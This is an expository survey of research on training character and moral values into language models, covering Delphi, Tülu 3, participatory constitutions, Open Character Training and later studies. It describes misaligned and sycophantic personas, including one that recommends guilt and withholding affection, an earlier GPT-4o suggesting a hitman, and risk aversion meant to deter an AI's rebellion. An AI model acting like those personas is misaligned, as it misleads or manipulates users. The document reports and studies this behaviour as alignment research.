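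Ai2 researchers said they were reluctant to decide morals for others even in their most direct attempt to teach a machine morality. Jiang and colleagues say they trained it on many people's judgments of simple cases partly to reduce the role of their own values. Most of those people were educated, white and American, and the researchers concede that complete neutrality may be impossible.

The Delphi demonstration received about three million queries within weeks, and many of its answers were bad. *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021, The New York Times) describes a psychologist who asked whether to kill one person to save others. Delphi said yes if it would save 100 people and no if it would save 101. When a software developer asked if she should die to avoid burdening her friends and family, Delphi said yes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* notes that Delphi called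 it okay to spend $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents but wasteful to spend $15 billion. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, agreement with people fell to a little over 80% on the public's questions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 146* records racially biased answers.

Ai2 soon added a disclaimer and made visitors accept terms of use. It also changed the website's introduction to each judgment from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". In its December newsletter, Ai2 called the project a first step and acknowledged the debate about its limitations.

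Some critics thought that better answers wouldn't solve the problem. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that a system that judges any situation tells people what they ought to do, even if its makers only meant to describe what people think. They also objected to averaging people's views, as Delphi's makers had done by using the majority view of three crowdworkers to settle labels. People work out and revise their ethics through argument, which a majority vote leaves out. And when an automated judgment does harm, the system can't take responsibility for it.

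Two of Tülu 3's 23 authors, Jena Hwang and Ronan Le Bras, had worked on Delphi and knew about the criticism at first hand. That criticism might well have made the institute prefer to train models on mathematics, but it doesn't seem to have put these two off the subject of machine morality. They also co-wrote the 2025 article, which argues that general alignment training isn't enough and that AI systems need explicit teaching about morality. The journal accepted it on December 4, 2024, two weeks after the release of Tülu 3.

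Ai2 also kept making moral choices in its safety data. Its stated reason for its choice of skills was the gap with companies, so the influence of Delphi on Tülu 3 is an inference. Still, it is a reasonable guess that Ai2 preferred moral choices that few people dispute. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, whereas Delphi had told people that they should have an abortion.

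### Leaving values to users

Some researchers would, on principle, leave the choice of a model's character to its users. In the 2025 essay, Lambert accepted that companies may give a model a default personality, but he thought it would be better in the long run if users could easily get a personality they like. He suggested testing how wide a range of characters and views a model can take on.

If this principle had shaped the open recipes, they should have trained models to adopt whatever personality a user requested and tested how well they did so. Ai2 mostly trained and tested models on following instructions about things like commas and paragraph counts. The principle is documented as Lambert's view in an essay published after Tülu 3, but the recipe doesn't seem to be based on it.

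A good reply is that helpfulness to the user is itself a value, because it puts the user's interests first. A model that leaves the ethics to the user will help the user deceive Priya. The developer also has to choose a default character for the many people who never specify one. A team that writes down no values still gives its model some, as Ai2's Dolci data showed. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) warns that a country building its own model without stated values may end up with those of the leading AI companies. This is fairly literally true of Tülu 3, because GPT-4o judged its preference pairs.

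### Choosing values in the open

Beltoft and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, also respond to the worry that researchers have no right to choose morals for others. They propose that citizens help write and keep revising a model's constitution. Using Denmark as an example, they want a document in which each statement has a source and readers can see who wrote it and for whom. Citizens would propose provisions, and a committee with real authority would decide on them.

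The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Suppose Danes disagree about whether a model should warn someone a user is trying to deceive. The provision counts as contested if the disagreement survives informed discussion, divides groups and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The constitution then includes both the majority's and the minority's rules, with the reasons for each. A model could explain both positions, follow the majority's rule by default, or leave the decision to a person. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open, for instance when the laws of two countries conflict.

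Recording disagreement answers part of Talat and colleagues' complaint, because nobody has to average it away. The obvious danger is that hostile groups capture the process. Beltoft and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest, hold half of the seats, and randomly chosen citizens hold the rest. An honest member mistakenly votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time, while a hostile member votes for one 95% of the time. With h hostile members, the expected number of votes for a harmful provision is

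0.95h + 0.15(50 − h) = 7.5 + 0.8h

This reaches the 25 votes needed when h is about 22. Since 25 members are honest developers, a typical harmful provision would pass only if nearly all of the 25 citizens on the committee were hostile.

Chance makes the process fail somewhat earlier. The process counted as reliable if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It stayed reliable until 55% of all citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. When hostile citizens instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, which mostly caused delays, the limit was 80%. Even with no hostile citizens, only 77% of the harmless proposals made it into the constitution, partly because the committee could review only 20 items per round.

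The encouraging thresholds depend heavily on the honest developers. Beltoft and colleagues varied the developers' share of seats while at least three quarters of citizens were hostile. Typically, almost every adopted provision was harmful when developers had a quarter of the seats or fewer, and almost none was when they had three quarters. The safest committee was one in which citizens had little power, which is awkward for a proposal about participation. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

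Before anyone has agreed to the rules, someone also has to decide who takes part in the process and how to settle disputes. Beltoft and colleagues accept this and ask the designers to be open about their mandate. They haven't yet tried the process with real citizens or trained a model on the result. Still, the proposal weakens the case for leaving values out, because researchers don't have to choose them alone, even though they remain responsible for how the choice is made.

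### Publications, jobs and neglected questions

Researchers also need papers and jobs. These incentives may explain the gap, since they would favor problems where a small change produces a better score, and researchers have done a lot of work on such problems. By November 2024, according to Lambert's launch essay, research after DPO had turned into "never-ending variants on the algorithm". *RainbowPO* combines such improvements and uses AlpacaEval as one of its measures. Outside contributors had already added more than 100 models to AlpacaEval's leaderboard. Studying character was a less certain project, and in early 2025 the only such study Lambert could think of doing was a one-off technical report on his findings.

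Leaderboards have become more valuable since then. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months of launching a testing service for businesses.

Academics could still publish on morality. The survey by Snoswell and colleagues includes 69 papers, and Delphi appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. But they mostly published this work separately from work on general assistants. The evidence about hiring is weaker. Microsoft hired much of the Olmo team, which shows that companies want people who can build general assistants, but not that anyone avoided working on character to get such a job.

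A list that Lambert published in November 2026 helps to separate the explanations. It names six questions about post-training that he considers "vastly underexplored":

1. How to design the software around a model that manages its context
2. How to create a model's personality, and how that affects safety, trust and adoption
3. How to produce open environments for reinforcement learning at scale
4. How to control how much reasoning a model uses
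5. How to predict what more reinforcement learning will achieve
6. What governs the performance of systems made of several models

Character training is second on one researcher's list of six neglected areas. The other five are neglected because they are expensive, new or difficult to measure, not because morals are contested or because values belong to users. The same causes could explain much of the neglect of character training. The list is only an opinion, but it suggests that moral reluctance isn't needed to explain the gap.

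### Which explanations carry most weight

The best-supported explanation is that open teams wanted to catch up with companies, which the Tülu 3 team described as its aim before anyone asked about character. The next best-supported explanation is measurement, and the two reinforced each other. Companies published scores for mathematics, coding and chat, so those were the areas where open teams could prove they had caught up. Lambert's lecture describes a similar drift across the field, in which researchers developed RLHF to align models with human preferences but now use it mainly to make models more effective.

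The cost of data affected who applied the target more than it affected the target itself. It pushed open teams towards using LLM judges, and therefore other people's criteria. People at Ai2 were reluctant to impose morals, but the Delphi researchers continued anyway, and the principle that values belong to users had little visible effect on the recipes. Incentives probably made everything else worse, although the evidence for their role is mostly circumstantial.

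On this reading, the lack of character training in open recipes is weak evidence about whether academics can do it, since the main open teams had chosen a different goal. Measurement is the more lasting problem, because an open team that catches up with the companies can choose a new goal but will still need a way to tell whether a model has become more honest or has only learned to sound honest.

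## Open Character Training: an academic method aimed at character

In November 2025, Sharan Maiya, Henning Bartsch, Nathan Lambert and Evan Hubinger published an open recipe for training a model's character, along with its code, data and finished models. The recipe is the most direct evidence so far on whether skill at training helpful assistants carries over to training values and character.

### What companies had disclosed

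In 2021 Anthropic wrote that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert calls this arguably the first public specification of a model's character. In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it used to train Claude, drawn from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Most of these principles were instructions to a model about which of two answers to prefer.

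Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explained why the company had added character training for Claude 3. Anthropic considered a model's traits part of alignment, not just a way to make the product more pleasant, because they affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations. The post rejects three ways for Claude to talk with people who disagree about politics or ethics. Adopting each user's views would be pandering. Holding "middle" views would still mean holding a single moral and political position. Claiming to have no opinions would mislead people, because models pick up leanings in training whether or not anyone intends it. Anthropic instead wanted Claude to be honest about its leanings and curious about other people's.

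The company wrote the traits as first-person statements. In one, Claude commits to telling the truth even when people want to hear something else, and in another it states that it can't remember past conversations. After Claude had written and ranked answers in the way Askell described, Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. The post lists about half a dozen of the traits. It says that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, possibly in part because of its character, but that making it engaging wasn't the main goal.

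Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Outsiders can compare the models with the spec, but it isn't a training procedure. In late 2025 a researcher got a Claude model to reproduce long passages of an unannounced "soul document" about who Claude should be, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the document. Outsiders know a fair amount about the characters these companies want, but much less about how to produce them.

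### From a constitution to preference pairs

Maiya and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, assistants that Meta, Alibaba and Google had already trained to help users and refuse dangerous requests. The new training therefore only had to change an existing character.

The team wrote a constitution for each of its eleven personas by hand and revised the wording after testing early models. Most of the constitutions have ten statements, but the one for the "flourishing" persona, a candid assistant that puts humanity's good first, has fifteen. The statements range from practical ones, such as helping with the legal reading of a question that could also be read as illegal, to sweeping ones, such as always doing what is best for humanity.

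The method also needs prompts that bring the character out. For each statement, the team wrote five prompts and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate another 45, or about 500 in total for a typical persona. The team also added general prompts from LIMA, a public dataset.

One of the paper's test questions, "How can I convince my doctor that I don't need an MRI?", shows how the method works. If it were a training prompt for the flourishing persona, two models would answer it:

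1. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reads the constitution first. Its instructions say that it deeply wants to express these traits but must not mention them. The team also writes the opening of its private reasoning, a sentence about wanting to act in line with its traits, and the teacher continues from there. Its final answer becomes the chosen one.
2. The student, for instance Llama, sees only the question. Its answer becomes the rejected one. The original Llama replied in a single sentence that it couldn't advise the user on how to deceive their doctor.

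The training data contain the question and the two answers, but not the constitution or the teacher's reasoning. DPO, with β set to 0.1, raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's. The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher did with the constitution, but without seeing it. The team added a per-token penalty for drift and, like Meta with Llama 3, an extra term for the chosen answer. This stage used about 6 million tokens per model and persona.

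To save computation, the team left the original network unchanged and trained a small addition to it, called a LoRA adapter. For a matrix of parameters W, the trained model uses

W + (α / r) · B · A

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the addition. The team used r = 64 and α = 128. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many.

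### Training on the model's own reflections

The second stage uses supervised fine-tuning on text that the student writes about itself. After DPO, the team gave the student its constitution and ten prompts, such as a request for a letter to an earlier version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography. The team sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt. For example, Llama, trained to be nonchalant, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

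The student also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Shorter conversations had often lacked creativity, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow. The student could talk about anything in half of the 2,000 conversations, and the team invited it to reflect in the other half. These conversations varied much more than the self-descriptions, and in one of them two sarcastic models analysed watching paint dry in great detail.

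The team fine-tuned the student for one pass over all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens, again leaving out the constitution. The idea is that a constitution of ten sentences leaves most of a character open, and the model can fill in the rest in ways that fit. The developers therefore don't write much of what the model learns about itself, and they would have to read the transcripts to see whether it had added something they didn't want.

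Llama's answers to the MRI question changed at each stage. After DPO, it warned that talking the doctor out of the scan could undermine the user's care, and suggested asking whether another test would do. After the second stage, it asked why the user was hesitant and offered to explain the procedure. It introduced its advice with "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing", a type of personal disclaimer that the team saw more often after this stage. The answers had become more considerate, but both listed radiation as a possible worry without mentioning that MRI scanners, unlike X-ray machines, don't use ionising radiation, which would have settled that worry.

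### Which traits the models choose

Maiya and colleagues tested for such changes by looking at which traits a model expressed when given a choice. They gave the model two words from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which one. The model then answered a real user's message from WildChat, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. The researchers used this test instead of personality questionnaires, which are a poor way to measure such changes because a model's descriptions of itself often don't match how people see it.

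The team collected 25,000 judged answers for each test and turned them into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. In its usual form, the predicted chance that a model picks trait A over trait B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Each trait appeared in about 350 comparisons.

Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and "anxious" ranked highest for Gemma in one version of the test. The average rank correlation between models was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical trait rankings. After training with the constitution for the "loving" persona, it rose to 0.87. The scores also spread out, so the models' preferences became stronger.

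Some of this agreement may have come from the teacher. All three students learned from GLM 4.5 Air, and they might have become more alike even without a constitution. The differences between personas are better evidence that the constitution matters, because the teacher was the same each time. The flourishing models moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, the loving ones became gentler and more contemplative, and the misaligned ones became more argumentative and less remorseful.

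Maiya and colleagues also point out that training reduced opposing traits, such as arrogance in the loving models, although the constitutions describe only the traits the team wanted. They conclude that the models learned the spirit of their constitutions as well as the letter. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but it is still informative that those that fell were the natural opposites of those that rose.

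### Staying in character under pressure

Developers can also give a model a persona by putting the constitution in its instructions or by using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity as it writes. To compare these methods with training, the team used 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions meant to break the character, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only."

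A small language model, trained on answers without these instructions, then guessed which of the eleven personas had written each answer. The team measured its success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the sarcastic persona, P is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and R is the share of the sarcastic model's answers that got that label. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among eleven personas scores about 0.09.

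Personas that relied on instructions broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. It also needed hand-tuned strengths, 0.7 for Llama and 525 for Gemma. Character training had the best average results, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

The second stage made a clearer difference in another test. The original model answered a user's question in its usual style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation. These were the F1 scores for the second answer:

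| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models more often copied the neutral style already in the conversation. The introspective data largely fixed this.

Developers may not always want this robustness. One of the eight instructions asks for a neutral tone, and a good assistant would usually comply, even if its default style is poetic. But the same robustness would be valuable if a user tried to talk a model out of being honest. The test would reward it in both cases, because it measures only whether the persona is still recognisable. Most of these personas are also fairly easy to recognise, because sarcasm, rhyme and constant apologies are obvious in a text.

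### Coherence and general ability

Steered models sometimes exaggerated their character until the answer became incoherent. When a user suggested that vaccines were mainly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a long run of capital letters and hyphenated words. The Llama model trained to be sarcastic gave a readable, mocking reply and pointed out that doctors generally get paid either way.

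To measure this, GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of answers and chose the more coherent one, given the intended persona. The team kept only verdicts that stayed the same when it swapped the order. The fully trained models won these shares:

| Compared with | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the instructions | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
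| DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

GLM was both the teacher and the judge. LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, so GLM may have favoured the trained models, which had learned to write like it, over the prompted and steered ones. The last row is more convincing because GLM had taught both of the models compared. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model-based judges and classifiers may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend repeating the tests with other judges and with people.

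They also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that character training doesn't reduce general ability, except in the misaligned persona. These are the scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
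| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

The misaligned persona's losses may be intentional, since its constitution includes instructions to give plausible but misleading advice. But Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both of the benevolent personas, roughly four times the statistical error. It gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. The conclusion is therefore a little too generous, because although most of the changes were small, Qwen's weren't, and the benchmarks didn't test programming or agentic work.

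### What the personas show about the method

The same procedure produced the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas, so its success is not a reason to prefer any of them. The misaligned models were subtler than the cartoonishly villainous ones in some earlier research. In one earlier study, a version of GPT-4o told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The character-trained Llama sympathised with her for feeling trapped and asked whether anything justified continuing the marriage. Maiya and colleagues restricted access to the misaligned models because of this subtlety.

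The paper describes its method as changing manner more than content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all decline, each in its own style. The refusal probably comes from Meta's training, since the original Llama also declines. But the method can evidently also change what a model advises, at least when the constitution calls for it. The sycophantic Llama agrees to help argue that all music since the 20th century is objectively bad, while the original offers counterarguments. The misaligned Llama, when asked how to assert control in a relationship, recommends guilt and withholding affection.

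The experiments don't show that the method can instil good judgement. None of the flourishing persona's fifteen statements is about helping one person deceive another, so it is hard to predict whether the model would write the message that keeps Priya from checking her figures. It would have to infer what to do from general statements about promoting human welfare and interpreting requests charitably. Whether it wrote the message or refused, its response would pass the tests if it sounded like the flourishing persona.

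The values didn't come entirely from academics either. The flourishing constitution is largely based on one from a 2023 Anthropic study of the principle "do what's best for humanity". Its statement about seeing things from many perspectives but openly disagreeing with unethical or mistaken views is word for word a trait that Anthropic published for Claude in 2024.

The team also mixed academia and industry. Maiya, the Cambridge student who led the work, had support from MATS and a publicly funded British doctoral training centre, but Hubinger worked at Anthropic, and nobody outside the project can tell how much that experience helped. Still, the tools and models were all public. The project used about 14 million tokens for each of 33 combinations of model and persona, which in total is roughly as much training text as the first stage of Tülu 3.

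Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, calls the subject "tractable for academics" and says the work was mostly careful data and evaluation. He found it easy to imprint a character on a model but hard to make the data match the intended character, because data meant to enforce a personality can go wrong in unexpected ways. He also thought the evaluations needed more work.

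### Attempts to repeat it

Because Maiya and colleagues released their models, others could test them directly. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the same classifier on ten of the personas. With ordinary chat prompts, the classifier got F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. These are close to the scores in the "Tell me more" test, though that test was harder, so the two sets of results agree less closely than they appear to.

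In the post's next test, the same models worked as agents that used tools and finished by sending an email. When the classifier read only the emails, its scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. These scores are well above chance and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models trained with DPO alone, but the characters were much harder to recognise. A reader suggested that the models might tone down their character in emails, whether or not they are working as agents. A sarcastic assistant that writes a plain business email may be behaving sensibly. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may also have missed signs of character that look different in an email.

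The blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* repeated the training from scratch and added a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, focusing on the sycophantic persona. The larger model changed less. Its rankings of the 144 traits before and after training had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the 8-billion-parameter model. When a user said the Earth was flat, the small model agreed, while the large one praised the user's curiosity but maintained that the Earth is round.

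This could mean that larger models are harder to train into a new character, which would be a problem for a method that academics mostly develop on small ones. It could also mean that a model with firmer knowledge is harder to turn into a flatterer, in which case a kinder or more honest persona might be easier to train. Results from one persona can't show which explanation is right. The blog post also used only 2,000 comparisons per model, or about 28 per trait, so its rankings are much noisier than the original ones.

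The same blogger tried reinforcement learning in place of DPO, with a reward model trained on the same pairs. The model began to repeat openings such as "A bold", and its answers became shorter and less varied. A stronger drift penalty fixed these problems, but then the model didn't become sycophantic at all. The blogger concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style instead of the character. This is plausible, because the chosen and rejected answers in every pair come from different models and differ in many ways besides character.

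*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* is also presented as a replication, but it offers only loose support because it changed the order of the stages and used its own five personas and measures. In 47 runs on Llama 3.1 8B, attempts to break the character succeeded 35% of the time, down from 65% before training. Ratings for reasoning and authenticity fell slightly. The author planned 440 runs but stopped after spending about $50, an amount almost any student could afford for experiments of this kind.

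### What researchers have tried since

More researchers have taken up character training since the paper appeared, and much of the new work changes the procedure. A short outside review, *[Review] Open Character Training*, raised the question of how DPO would compare with on-policy distillation, the method Xiaomi used to combine its specialist models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents about its specification before the usual alignment training. Other researchers have begun to study what happens after a character is trained. *Side Effects of Character Training* covers side effects on other traits, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) covers the influence of later reinforcement learning on the character.

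Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, made progress on measurement by choosing a trait with an exact definition. The team, which included researchers at Columbia University and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models to be averse to risk when money or other resources are at stake. The reasoning is that an AI system with bad goals might then accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. The constitution states how much the model should value an amount of money x:

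u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth the same as a guaranteed $38. A model with the right degree of caution should therefore take a guaranteed $40 instead of the flip, but turn down a guaranteed $5. The formula determines the correct answer to each decision, so the researchers don't need a judge's opinion of whether the model seems cautious.

They used on-policy distillation, and the teacher was a frozen copy of the student with the constitution in its instructions. This avoids the worry that students are only copying another model's style. They tested four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, all larger than those of Maiya and colleagues. All four followed the constitution well when it was in their instructions. After training without it, the two Gemma models came close to their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Lambert had also found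 Qwen's personality harder to change.

Statements of identity in the constitution, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures for handling a risky decision. This supports the first-person style that Anthropic and Maiya and colleagues had used. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. Training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

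Risk aversion is an unusually convenient trait, because economists had already written down what it requires. Honesty and compassion have no such formula.

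## Whether trained values generalize and last

Researchers who train a value such as honesty into a model need the model to act on that value in situations it never trained on, and to keep doing so after developers train it for something else. A good score on the training task is little evidence of either. Several teams have run experiments on both questions.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

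Like risk aversion, moral rules for simple games can be defined exactly, because the outcomes are numbers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B to play the prisoner's dilemma. All three worked at University College London, and two also worked at the University of Bologna.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

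The model played repeatedly against tit-for-tat, a simple program that copies its opponent's last move. After each batch of games, PPO adjusted the model using one of four rewards:

- Game: R = g_M
- Deontological: R = −3 if the model defects after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- Utilitarian: R = g_M + g_O
- Game and deontological: R = g_M − 3 if the model defects after its opponent cooperated, and g_M otherwise

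Here g_M and g_O are the points the model and its opponent get in the current round. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, in this case "do not defect against a cooperator". Utilitarian ethics judges it by everyone's total welfare. An answer that named neither of the two permitted moves got −6.

Suppose both players cooperated last time, so tit-for-tat is about to cooperate again. The model's two moves would earn these rewards:

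| Reward | Cooperate (3 points each) | Defect (4 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 3 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Game and deontological | 3 | 1 |

Only the selfish reward favours defecting. The two moral rewards differ after both players defect, when the tit-for-tat opponent will defect again. The deontological rule forbids neither move in that case, so its reward is 0 for both. The utilitarian reward is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

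Training mostly worked as intended. The selfish model learned to defect, the deontological one almost never betrayed a cooperator, and the utilitarian one learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. A model that had learned to be selfish in the first half of training became more cooperative once the researchers switched it to a moral reward. All this happened even though the researchers prompted the model to seek the highest score for itself.

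Tennant and colleagues then gave the models four other games with new names for the moves. The deontological model followed its rule in all of them. The utilitarian model kept cooperating, even in a game where a utilitarian should defect because each player gets 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate. It had learned to make the move that maximised total points in the training game, rather than to work out which move would do so in each new game.

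Even the cooperation depended partly on how the researchers presented the game. When they swapped the meanings of the two original move names, the models tended to stick with the familiar name, which made the selfish model look moral and the moral ones look selfish. In a version without points, the models chose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Their choices were closer to random, though the models trained on moral rewards still leaned towards helping.

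The project ran on a single graphics processor and needed no LLM judge, because the rewards came from the game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a supervised version of the idea. It calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then uses OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o to imitate those moves.

*MoralReason* (2025) uses written dilemmas, which are closer to ordinary moral questions. It reports using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train models to reason according to different schools of ethics. On dilemmas outside the training data, utilitarian training raised the score for utilitarian reasoning from 0.21 to 0.96. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66, but the score fell when training continued. Training for virtue ethics, which asks what a person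 of good character would do, worked less well. This may be because utilitarian and deontological verdicts can be stated as a sum or a rule, which makes them easier to reward.

### Four constitutions and a few hundred refusals

Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Indiana University investigated whether teaching a model to refuse one kind of harmful request also makes it behave better in other areas.

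They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on Stanford's Alpaca data, which made it helpful but not safe. It gave harmful answers to 92% of the 240 dangerous or abusive requests they took from the HarmBench test. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Under the consequentialist constitution, the model should judge actions by their outcomes, and under the deontological one, by duties and prohibitions. Under the virtuous one, it should reason well and act with honesty and justice. Under the subordinate one, adapted from Aristotle's account of natural slaves, it should take its goals from humans.

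To make training data, the team followed Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The unsafe model answered a harmful request, and Hermes 3, a 405-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, criticised and rewrote the answer in line with one constitution. After three rounds, the rewritten answer became an example for supervised fine-tuning. Each final model trained on 500 such examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The safety examples covered either many kinds of harm, only harassment or only illegal acts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the results. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

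| Constitution | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

The effects of narrow training clearly spread to other kinds of harm. For a stricter test, the team removed every harassment example that touched on chemical or biological dangers, then tested the models on those dangers. Harmful answers fell from 98% to between 32% and 44%. Models trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to between 13% and 29% of requests for misinformation, down from 91%. The virtuous model was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment alone, so a test that resembles the training data is a poor guide to which constitution will generalise best.

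These results show that refusal generalizes, but all four constitutions led to refusals. The team trained no model on ordinary refusals for comparison, so the results don't show how much the constitutions added. To distinguish the constitutions' effects, the team also asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Before constitutional training, the model took the utilitarian side on 61% of the relevant statements and the deontological side on 63%. The three consequentialist models took the utilitarian side on 75% to 84% and the deontological side on 13% to 56%. The two narrow deontological models took the deontological side on about 95%. The virtuous constitution could not raise agreement with virtue ethics much, because the original model already took that side 93% of the time. The broad subordinate model mostly hedged.

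Training a model to refuse harassment requests changed its answers about moral theory, but the training answers themselves contained a good deal of theory. In one example, a user asks for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation, and the deontological answer includes an explanation that rightness depends on moral norms, not on good consequences. A model that has imitated hundreds of such answers may agree with a similar statement because the wording is familiar. The test includes no situation in which the theories would require different actions, such as one where a lie would protect someone.

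The coworker request, which resembles the one about Priya, also makes it unclear whose judgement the models learned. Under the subordinate constitution, the model should accept the user's goals, although it should also support human society. Hermes turned the model's answer into a refusal here too, partly on the mistaken grounds that the answer, rather than the user, had proposed harming the coworker's reputation. The refusal probably came as much from Hermes's own habits as from the constitution.

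This research took very little computing. Training all the models took a few hours on one A100 graphics processor, and generating the test answers took another five to ten hours.

### Reflections in the pretraining data

A base model forms most of its habits before supervised fine-tuning, so the values that fine-tuning adds may be superficial. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put a constitution into the pretraining text. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne, led the work.

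They took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the open collection behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models, and used a classifier to find harmful documents. They added an equally large sample of harmless ones, which brought the total to about 51 million documents, a tenth of the collection. An open Qwen3.5 model read the constitution and the first part of each document, then wrote a comment from the point of view of a well-behaved assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Each comment followed the marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies in conversation.

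The base model therefore learned to predict the document and this assistant's comments on it. In post-training, the team fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations to connect the assistant in the comments with the one that talks to users. The prompts came from WildChat and two of the safety collections used for Tülu 3, and the Qwen model wrote the answers in the same persona.

The team trained five versions of a three-billion-parameter model and gave them identical post-training. The first version had the comments in its data throughout pretraining, the second had the same comments only near the end, and the third had them at both times. The other two had no comments, and one of these also left out the harmful documents. The first two versions trained on exactly the same tokens, so the difference between them comes from timing.

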